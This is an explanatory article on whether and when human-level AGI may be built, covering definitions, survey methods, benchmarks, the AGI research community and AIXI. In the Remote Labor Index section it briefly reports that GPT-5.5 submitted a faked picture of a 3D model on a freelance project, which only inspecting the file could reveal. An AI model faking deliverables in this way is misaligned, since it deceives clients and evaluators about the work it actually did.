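# Human-level artificial general intelligence: whether it can be built, and when AGI researchers and their institutions expect it

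## Background: the question and how a timeline is stated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that performs at human level across the whole range of mental tasks. Unlike a program that only plays chess, an AGI could learn chess, keep a company's accounts, plan an experiment and draft a contract, all about as well as people do. Researchers have wanted to build such a machine since the 1950s, and pollsters have been asking them when it will arrive since at least the early 1970s. Their answers have always ranged from a few years to never, but recently they have shifted much earlier. Governments and companies now plan around these forecasts, so it matters how reliable they are.

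Arguments about AGI often run three questions together: whether it can be built at all, whether AI companies' current methods would produce it if developed further, and when it will arrive. An answer to one does not settle the others. A researcher may think that the brain is a physical system engineers can in principle match, but expect AGI to be far off because they consider today's systems a dead end. Another may have no doubts about the methods and still expect years of delay because chips, data or electricity will run short.

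*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review that language models largely drafted and researchers then checked. It describes the dispute over whether present methods can lead to AGI as arguably the central one in AGI forecasting. According to the review, people who expect larger versions of today's systems to suffice date AGI to the late 2020s or early 2030s, while people who think new ideas are needed give dates from the 2030s to the 2050s and beyond. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a poll of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013, before the current systems existed. They found no relevant correlation between the research approaches respondents favoured and the dates they gave. Cognitive science drew the most votes among the listed approaches, and about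 a third of respondents ticked "currently completely unknown" methods.

### From thinking machines to "AGI"

AI research began with the aim of building general intelligence. In the 1955 proposal that launched the field, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Promises of human-level AI within a few decades soon followed, and failed. The work turned out to be very hard, and most researchers moved to what is now called narrow AI, which means systems for one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising speech. This is the history as told by the organisers of the AGI Conference series, who want the field to return to its first aim. Müller and Bostrom, who are not part of that group, give much the same account. They wrote that by the time of their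 poll, general AI had become a distant guiding idea for most of the field, and only a small minority pursued it directly.

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997, in a paper Gubrud presented at a nanotechnology conference. *Nanotechnology and International Security* argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would destabilise relations between armed states. Its definition of the term is close to later ones. It covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The criterion is whether they can replace people in this work, so they need not be conscious or resemble a brain.

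Hardly anyone noticed, and the name spread through a second, separate coinage, which Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. In about 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, and their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book came out under that title in 2005. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. The editors disliked it because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

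Goertzel never much liked the word "general" in AGI, since every real system will be better at some problems than at others. If generality comes in degrees, forecasters must decide how general a system has to be to count as AGI before they can give a date, and they set different thresholds.

### What today's systems are

Most of the current argument over dates concerns large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple connected units, with a number (a "weight") for the strength of each connection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, the network predicts what comes next in vast amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever it is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training,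 developers refine the model with worked examples and with rewards for answers that human raters prefer or that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. More recently, they have trained models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which takes extra computation at the time of use and has helped most with mathematics, science and code.

An AI agent is a system that acts with limited human oversight, whereas a plain chatbot only replies to messages. Developers typically build an agent by connecting a language model to software that lets it plan, browse the web, run programs, check the results and try again.

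Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of tasks. A well-known one, Massive Multitask Language Understanding, has exam-style questions across many subjects. Sarma and colleagues report that the top score was about 44% in 2020 and that several models scored above 86% by 2024, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. Once scores cluster near the top, the benchmark no longer separates good systems from better ones, and its questions may also have leaked into the training text. So even an accurate forecast of when AI will pass a benchmark is not a forecast of AGI.

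Scaling means improving AI with more computation, more data and larger models while the methods stay broadly the same. The case for it rests on a regularity called a scaling law. Roughly, a model's prediction error *L* falls with training computation *C* as a power law, *L* = *aC*^(−*b*), where *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. Each doubling of computation then removes about the same fraction of the remaining error. If each doubling removed 5% (an invented figure), ten doublings would increase computation about a thousandfold and remove about 40% of the error. The computation behind leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to estimates that Sarma and colleagues cite. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes four or five years. The formula does not measure how much general ability a model gains as its prediction error falls.

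In December 2026 the strongest AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a full day or longer. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing part of those companies' research. AI has also solved well-known mathematics problems that had been open for decades. Only a year earlier, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably do some programming tasks of about half an hour. They also called the abilities of AI systems "jagged", meaning very good at some hard things and poor at some easy ones. AI systems are still uneven in this way and, for instance, are much worse at controlling a robot's body than at writing code.

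### Reading a timeline

Forecasters call a dated expectation of this kind a timeline. No careful forecaster is certain of a single year, so a proper timeline gives the probability that AGI will have been built by the end of each year, with some chance by 2030, for example, and a larger chance by 2040. Plotted against the years, these probabilities form a curve that never falls, because AGI built by 2030 still counts in 2040. The curve may level off below 100%, and the remaining probability is the chance that AGI is never built.

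Surveys ask for a few points on the curve, in one of two formats. One common format asks for the years by which AGI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. The 50% year is the median, which headlines usually report. The other format fixes the years and asks for the chance of AGI by each. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives results from a survey of machine learning researchers in both forms. For "human/high-level machine intelligence", the 2019 sample gave a 10% chance by 2034, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2107. On the same curve, the chance was 5% by 2030, 18% by 2040 and 34% by 2050.

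The question's format affects the answers, though in principle it should not. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, randomly assigned respondents to give either probabilities for fixed years or years for fixed probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The fixed-year format produced answers that implied later dates.

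In group results, "median" can mean the year by which one respondent sees a 50% chance, or the middle answer across all respondents. Müller and Bostrom's overall 50% figure of 2040 combines the two, since each respondent named a personal 50% year and 2040 was the middle one. The average of the same answers was 2081. Respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late answers pulled the average up, and no answer could be early enough to offset them. Seven people answered "never" to the 50% question and 28 to the 90% question. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages, so the published years are, if anything, a little early.

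Suppose a forecaster named Ruth tells a newspaper that she expects "AGI by 2040". Readers cannot tell whether she thinks AGI by then is nearly certain, as likely as not, or merely possible. Now suppose she gives a fuller forecast of 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040, and 90% by 2080. She sees a 10% chance of AGI within about four years, which is high enough to matter to anyone whose job is to prepare for an early arrival. She gives 40% to the 2030s, another 40% to the following four decades, and the remaining 10% to later than 2080 or never.

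She also gives a 50% chance that AGI will not arrive by 2040. If it doesn't, and she has learned nothing else, she should remove the probability she gave to dates up to 2040 and rescale the rest to total 100%. Of the 50 points that remain before rescaling, 40 fall between 2040 and 2080. If she spreads them evenly over those years, her new median is about 2065. Someone who had recorded only the two medians would accuse her of pushing the date back by 25 years, though she has not changed her mind.

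A single year also conceals what she thinks about methods. Imagine that her curve comes from sorting 100 possible futures like this:

| Ruth's 100 futures | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2080 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods suffice (50) | 10 | 41 | 50 | 0 |
| AGI needs new ideas (45) | 0 | 9 | 40 | 5 |
| Nobody can build it (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All (100) | 10 | 50 | 90 | 10 |

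Her median would move to about 2035 if she became sure that present methods suffice, and to about 2060 if she became sure that they do not. Her "2040" combines these two cases and is not her estimate for either.

Adamczewski therefore advises against summarizing a survey by its median year alone, and asks for at least two points on the probability curve. He summarizes the 2023 AI Impacts survey as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, combining its questions about automating all tasks and all occupations. The 55-year gap is a large part of the finding. Readers who worry mainly about an early arrival may prefer a lower point on the curve, such as the year by which a group gives AGI a 25% chance. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, lists that year for each of the expert groups it compares.

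Most timelines are also conditional. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and an earlier poll by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom was conditional on no global catastrophe halting progress. A large war would presumably count as a disruption. It is much less clear whether a government ban on large training runs would count, and respondents may have interpreted the condition differently. The condition makes the dates earlier than they would be in an unconditional forecast. If Ruth gives AGI a 50% chance by 2040 assuming no disruption, but sees a 10% chance of a disruption that would rule it out by then, her overall chance for 2040 is 45%.

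Some forecasts have a much stronger condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the institute's own panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree by 2100, so 2050 is not the experts' overall median date for AGI. Multiplying the probabilities gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and an even chance by the late 2050s, though this is a rough estimate because the figures are medians of separate answers.

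Forecasters who name a year for AGI may mean different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capable system, probably inside the company that made it, from its wide use in products and workplaces and from its measurable effects on the economy or security. The gaps between these stages can be long. American manufacturing as a whole saw productivity gains from electricity only two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, although software spreads faster than motors and wiring. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

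## What counts as human-level general intelligence

Published definitions of AGI differ on which tasks a machine must do, which people it must match or beat, how much it may cost to run, and whether people must actually be using it for the work or it only has to be capable of it. These differences are large enough that the AI systems of late 2026 clearly meet some definitions and clearly fail others.

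### A hard case

An AI system in late 2026 might prove famous theorems but fail most of the paid freelance projects it attempts. This example partly combines results from different models, because AI companies found some of the proofs with unreleased models, while the freelance scores are for models on sale.

Those scores come from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which uses 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the hiring website Upwork, had already completed. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took over 100 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent passes if its work is at least as good and a reasonable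 client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 16.1%, with a spending cap of $150 a project, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The report says human judges are still needed because AI judges overrated another model, GPT-5.5, almost threefold. On one project GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model's file could have noticed. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) lists a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice that of the next best model listed.

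The strongest model still fails nearly six projects in ten. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

The index is not a fair sample of all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require dealing with other people, which probably makes the test easier than a real job. They also left out some programming, which is what AI does best, because evaluators could not easily inspect work such as back-end development in a browser. The true figure for remote work could therefore be higher or lower than 41.3%.

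The comparison group matters more, because a specialist completed each project and no single person could have done them all. A good architect would fail the animation projects and most of the others. A score of 41.3% therefore shows that the system cannot yet replace the freelancers as a group, but it doesn't show that it is less able than an individual freelancer.

### Definitions without a human yardstick

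Some definitions avoid the question of which people to use by not mentioning people at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to humans, dogs and chess programs alike. In words, they measure "an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in the set *E*

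- *π* is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- *μ* is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. A game of chess is one example.
- *E* is the set of all environments whose rule a computer could calculate and whose total reward stays within a limit.
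- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Υ(*π*), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit environment about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is best. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58. An agent that favors simple patterns will do well in the environments with the most weight.

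IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward in chess, which has a small weight because its rules take many bits to describe, and it can do nothing in other environments. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would rank above it.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can calculate *K*. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop and give the right output. A search can find shorter programs, but it can never prove that none remain. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and offer a practical substitute.

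The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the formula. This objection is serious because different weights could rank the same agents differently. A more basic problem for forecasting is that the formula doesn't mark the human level on its scale and ignores the cost of running the agents it ranks. The theorem-proving system almost certainly outranks Deep Blue, but the formula cannot show whether that system has reached AGI.

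Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system has finite computing power, and it must respond in time to problems that can arrive at any moment and may be unlike any it has met before. A program that has a guaranteed method for solving its problem, and enough time to run it, is not intelligent in this sense, however hard the problem is. An ideal agent with unlimited computation could get the highest score on Legg and Hutter's scale and still not be intelligent by Wang's definition.

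Language models are hard to classify under Wang's definition too. Their weights normally stay fixed while they work, but they do adapt within a task, for instance by changing their plan. People who accept the definition could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough. The definition doesn't set a human level either. Researchers who work on general intelligence were still debating it in 2020, when the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* devoted a whole issue to a symposium on it (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020). The contributors included Legg, the deep learning researcher François Chollet, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton and Wang himself.

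### Comparing a machine with a person

Google DeepMind's definition has several levels instead of a single threshold. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade a system by how well it performs and by how wide a range of tasks it performs at that level. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system beats everyone. The percentiles count only people who have the skill in question, so a machine's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults.

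Morris and colleagues assign a general system a level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The system does not need a body, and it does not have to be in use, because laws or public opinion might keep a capable system out of workplaces. They rated ChatGPT and its rivals of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI", and consider "Competent AGI" the best match for many older definitions of AGI.

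Whether the late-2026 system is a Competent AGI depends on what "most cognitive tasks" means. The system is far above the 50th percentile at proving theorems and apparently below it on many design projects. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass, though they expect that share to be very high but less than 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions by how well they could settle a dispute, gives only partial marks for how the levels are tied to percentiles. It also finds that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels and that certification remains linked to Google DeepMind, which has its own systems to grade. The company's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), acknowledges that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with people.

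*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does specify the tasks. It defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI.

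| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From decoding words to composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning lasting new information | 0 | 0 |
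| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The famous theorem and the freelance projects in the hard case make little difference to this score. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, which is tested only up to calculus, so proving a famous theorem would add nothing, and freelance projects are not on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to measure "human-level" AI, which has the abilities of one educated person, rather than "economy-level" AI, which has the combined skills of many specialists. The newer system's score would depend on more basic abilities, above all whether it can remember what a user taught it a month earlier.

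Critics object to the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing new can be generally intelligent, however many points it earns for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the plain average with a measure that accounts for how balanced the abilities are. These criticisms don't affect the threshold, since the definition requires 100% and a system with no long-term memory could never pass. But they are a good reason not to read 57% as "more than halfway to AGI", because the missing points may be the hardest to get.

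### Comparing a machine with the workforce

Forecasters more often define AGI in terms of work. OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition sets no limit on cost and does not specify which humans the systems must outperform. Morris and colleagues add that it seems to require deployment, since an unused system produces no economic value. Whether physical work counts is also unclear, though they suspect it doesn't, since OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. The late-2026 system fails this definition whether or not physical work counts, because it matches rather than outperforms the professional, and does so on fewer than half of a set of purely digital projects.

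Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents about a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". This sounds like a low bar, because the machine only has to match a typical human, which is easier than outperforming people. Taken literally, the comparison is strange, since a typical human cannot perform surgery at all. For surgery, most respondents presumably thought of a typical surgeon. Many professions also require hands, so a system without a capable robot body would not meet this definition, even if it excelled at mathematics.

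AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses the same initials, HLMI, for a much stronger standard. It says high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The question adds "Think feasibility, not adoption", so machines must be able to do the tasks but need not be in use. The survey's other standard, full automation of labor (FAOL), applies when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that people could build machines to do each one better and more cheaply than human workers.

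The word "every" makes both standards very demanding, because a single exception is enough to fail. The researchers surveyed gave much later dates for FAOL than for HLMI, even though the two standards look almost equivalent. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a more exact standard for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system is compared with how professionals performed in 2025, so the standard does not rise as they start to work with AI. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. If a person would charge $200 for a report, the AI may cost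 up to $1,000 under LEAP but must cost less than $200 under HLMI.

A footnote to the institute's own summary describes the standard differently, as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which is well above the 90th percentile. The late-2026 system fails both versions. To pass, it would have to beat nearly all animators and architects, whose work is largely non-physical, at nearly everything they do. Cost seems to be a smaller obstacle than quality. In the July test, Claude Fable 5's spending cap was already below the median human price, but most of its work was still not good enough. The standard also requires commercial availability, so a model that proves theorems inside a company does not count until customers can buy it.

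### Whether AGI is already here

Some researchers think AGI already exists. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGIs, because they could discuss almost anything and attempt a vast range of tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth without reliable performance is not enough. That reply became somewhat less convincing as models improved, and *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, made a stronger case. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the argument at length alongside replies from philosophers. The argument has several separable premises.

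Chen and colleagues define a generally intelligent system as one that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They say there is no exact threshold, but people recognise clear cases without one. Daniel Story replied that they do not keep to this definition, because they define general intelligence by what humans can do but call it an anthropocentric bias when critics object that language models have no bodies. The problem is real but easily fixed by excluding physical skills from the definition, as Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues do. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the question of whether a system has human-level intelligence, because if such intelligence is a collection of different abilities, the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

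People judge each other's intelligence by behaviour, without examining each other's brains, and Chen and colleagues also think we should judge machines this way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin answered with an old counterexample, a look-up table that stores a reply to every possible message and so could behave perfectly while understanding nothing. He added that what we infer from a thing's behaviour should depend on what we know about its origin. For example, a glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but not if many people have been making convincing fakes.

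Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, support the same point with an experiment. Language models and people rated the reliability of news sources, and their final verdicts often agreed. But where the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers. This is better evidence than the look-up table because it predicts that models and people will behave differently in cases where a careful person would say "I don't know". The table shows only that good behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence. Somebody would have had to find the proofs before storing them in the table, and the AI proofs of 2026 were not produced that way.

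Chen and colleagues then claim that current models meet the standard, because the models perform at the level of experts in several fields and we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that developers train models on material close to the benchmarks, and that performance drops when conditions change slightly. They also dismissed AI's early successes with open mathematics problems as a fast search through known techniques, but that argument no longer holds after the mathematical results of late 2026. The freelance results support their doubts about whether models can do ordinary work. Those results do not refute Chen and colleagues, however, since any individual human would also fail most of the projects.

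The remaining premise is that the models' known weaknesses do not matter. Chen and colleagues compare models, which rarely act unless asked, to the Oracle of Delphi, which also spoke only when consulted. They accept that models need far more examples than a child does, but argue that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. Will Conner, in the discussion at Daily Nous, thought this argument too hasty. It is plausible that a general intelligence must carry knowledge into new areas and form new goals when circumstances change, and the oracle comparison does not show otherwise.

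This is the weakest part of the case. Someone who has already mastered chess does not need to learn it again, but a new employee has to learn the job. Morris and colleagues discuss a definition from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, which requires AGI to be able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. Under this definition, a system that learns slowly or forgets what it has learned falls short in the ability that defines AGI. Chen and colleagues therefore have a good case if AGI means performing as broadly and as well as one ordinary person at a desk, but a poor one if it means an employee who can learn any job.

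### Whether to drop the term

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that disputes like this are a reason for researchers to pursue several specific goals instead of AGI, and to let more disciplines and communities help choose them. In their view, people cite progress towards "AGI" as if they agreed on what it was, and the target is so vague that it is hard to say what result would count as failure. They also think that definitions of AGI present value judgements as technical ones. OpenAI's wording makes economic value the goal of research without arguing that it should be, and Legg and Hutter's formula treats intelligence as something one can define without deciding which abilities are worth having.

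They are right that the word "AGI" alone is too vague for a forecast. But they object to AGI as a research goal, and one can forecast an event without wanting it. Their objection also doesn't apply to a forecast with an exact standard. The LEAP wording, for example, would work just as well if the institute replaced "AGI" with any other name. The vagueness of the term is also a reason to read each forecast's wording before its date.

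| Definition | Tasks | Compared with | Cost limit | Ability or use | Systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | All computable environments | Nobody | None | Ability | Undecided: no human mark on the scale |
| Wang | Any, including unfamiliar ones | Nobody | Must work with scarce resources | Ability | Undecided: unclear what counts as adapting |
| Morris and colleagues, "Emerging AGI" | Most cognitive tasks | Unskilled people | None | Ability | Meet |
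| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | Most cognitive tasks | 50th percentile of skilled adults | None | Ability | Undecided: no task list or pass mark |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | One well-educated adult | None | Ability | Undecided: GPT-5 failed in 2025, with 57% |
| Chen and colleagues | Almost all cognitive tasks | A human | None | Ability | Disputed: they say it is met |
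| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | A typical human | None | Ability | Fail |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans, unspecified | None | Unclear | Fail |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Ability | Fail |
| AI Impacts, FAOL | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Ability | Fail |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | 90% of non-physical tasks in every non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Five times human cost | Ability, in a product on sale | Fail |

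## The AGI research community: its society, conference and journal

The term AGI first caught on among a small group of researchers who thought most of their field had given up on general intelligence. They still have their own society, annual conference and journal. Pollsters have more than once asked conference attendees when AGI will arrive, so it matters who these researchers are, what they are trying to build and how far they have got.

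### The society

The AGI Society is a Delaware nonprofit. Its first board of eight took office in September 2011, according to the society's *Governance*. The current board consists of six of those eight, according to the society's *Leadership & Board*: Ben Goertzel (chair), Pei Wang (vice chair), Matt Iklé, Marcus Hutter, Kristinn Thórisson and Joscha Bach.

The AGI Society's *About* lists five aims: helping AGI developers cooperate, promoting their research, holding meetings, publishing, and telling the public about AGI. A newer mission statement is much grander, aiming to "[n]avigate society through the transition to AGI." People can join as members and meet in local chapters, which are meant to get specialists from different fields talking regularly. The society raises money from conference sponsors and from donors, who can give in Bitcoin and two other cryptocurrencies.

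It also depends heavily on SingularityNET, an organisation that Goertzel runs and that raised money by selling its own cryptocurrency. In 2022 all four members of the conference's organising committee and 12 of the 40 members of its programme committee belonged to SingularityNET, according to a list from the AGI Society. The 2026 conference brochure still gives a SingularityNET contact address. These ties don't show that the research is bad, but SingularityNET is also developing Goertzel's own AGI design, so he has a stake in his claims about which methods will work.

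### The conference and the journal

The conference series began with a workshop in Bethesda, near Washington, in May 2006, and Goertzel and Wang edited the workshop's proceedings. The first full conference took place in Memphis in March 2008. *Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists one for every year from then to 2025, when it was held in Reykjavik.

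The 2026 meeting ran from 27 to 30 July at San Francisco State University. Many of the speakers listed in Chainwire's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026) made their names outside the AGI community. They include the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs. Another speaker, Alexander Lerchner, came from Google DeepMind. The programme also had an "Investor Day", and the four paper prizes totalled $3,500.

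Springer publishes the proceedings. The 2026 volume, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Iklé, Franz and colleagues, 2026), contains 60 full papers selected from 167 submissions. Springer promises "an explosion in the diversity of approaches" and says that old assumptions about design should be discarded. This diversity is a mixed sign after 19 conferences, because a field closing in on a working design would be dropping approaches rather than still adding them.

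The AGI research community is small compared with that of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences for mainstream AI research. The AGI conference's 2025 figures come from its proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), and the mainstream figures come from ICML (2026).

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted papers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
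| AGI-24 | 55 | 25 | 45% |
| AGI-25 | 179 | 72 | 40% |
| AGI-26 | 167 | 60 | 36% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 27% |

ICML accepted about 109 times as many papers as AGI-26 in the same month, and had 20,456 people on site and 2,333 online. The AGI Society's *The 19th Annual AGI Conference* gives the AGI conference's attendance as over 500 a year, including people who watch online. But according to the press release for the same conference, the series has welcomed "over 1,000" people since 2008. Both figures can be true only if most of the 500 return each year or if the total since 2008 leaves out the online audience.

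The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* is smaller still. Wang edits it from Temple University in Philadelphia, and it is free to read. Its stated frequency is two issues a year, but it publishes far less than that suggests. dblp lists two articles in Volume 14, for 2023. No volume is dated 2024, and the next one came out in November 2025. It was a special issue on cognitive architectures (designs for a complete mind) and included a 59-page professional memoir by Paul Rosenbloom, one of the creators of the Soar architecture. Volume 16 began in May 2026. The conference proceedings are therefore the place to look for the community's current work.

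The field is small, and the same names recur. Goertzel wrote or co-wrote five of the 72 papers from 2025, and Wang and Bowen Xu won a prize for best paper. A poll at such a conference samples people who know one another's work well, most of whom have built their careers on the assumption that AGI is possible.

### Four research programmes

**AIXI.** Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, is a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Before each action, the agent goes through these steps:

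1. It considers every computer program that could be producing its world, and throws out those that contradict anything it has seen so far.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, as in Legg and Hutter's later measure of intelligence.
3. For every possible plan, it works out the total reward that each program predicts up to some time limit, and averages these totals by weight.
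4. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest average, observes what happens, and starts again.

Suppose AIXI faces two levers, and only two programs fit its experience so far, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so the weights are 80% and 20%. The left lever gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right, the right lever gives a reward of 10 if the longer one is right, and otherwise neither gives anything. Looking one step ahead, AIXI values the left lever at 0.8 and the right at 2, so it presses the right one. If it gets no reward, it rules out the longer program and presses the left lever from then on.

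Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published a cut-down version that considers a restricted family of predictions and samples possible futures instead of trying them all. It learned noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man from observations and rewards alone. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter proved that even the ideal AIXI can behave badly if the programming language used to measure program length is badly chosen. It may repeat one pointless routine for ever because it gives too much weight to the possibility that any departure would end all rewards. AIXI is much more useful for stating and proving things about very capable agents than as a plan for building one.

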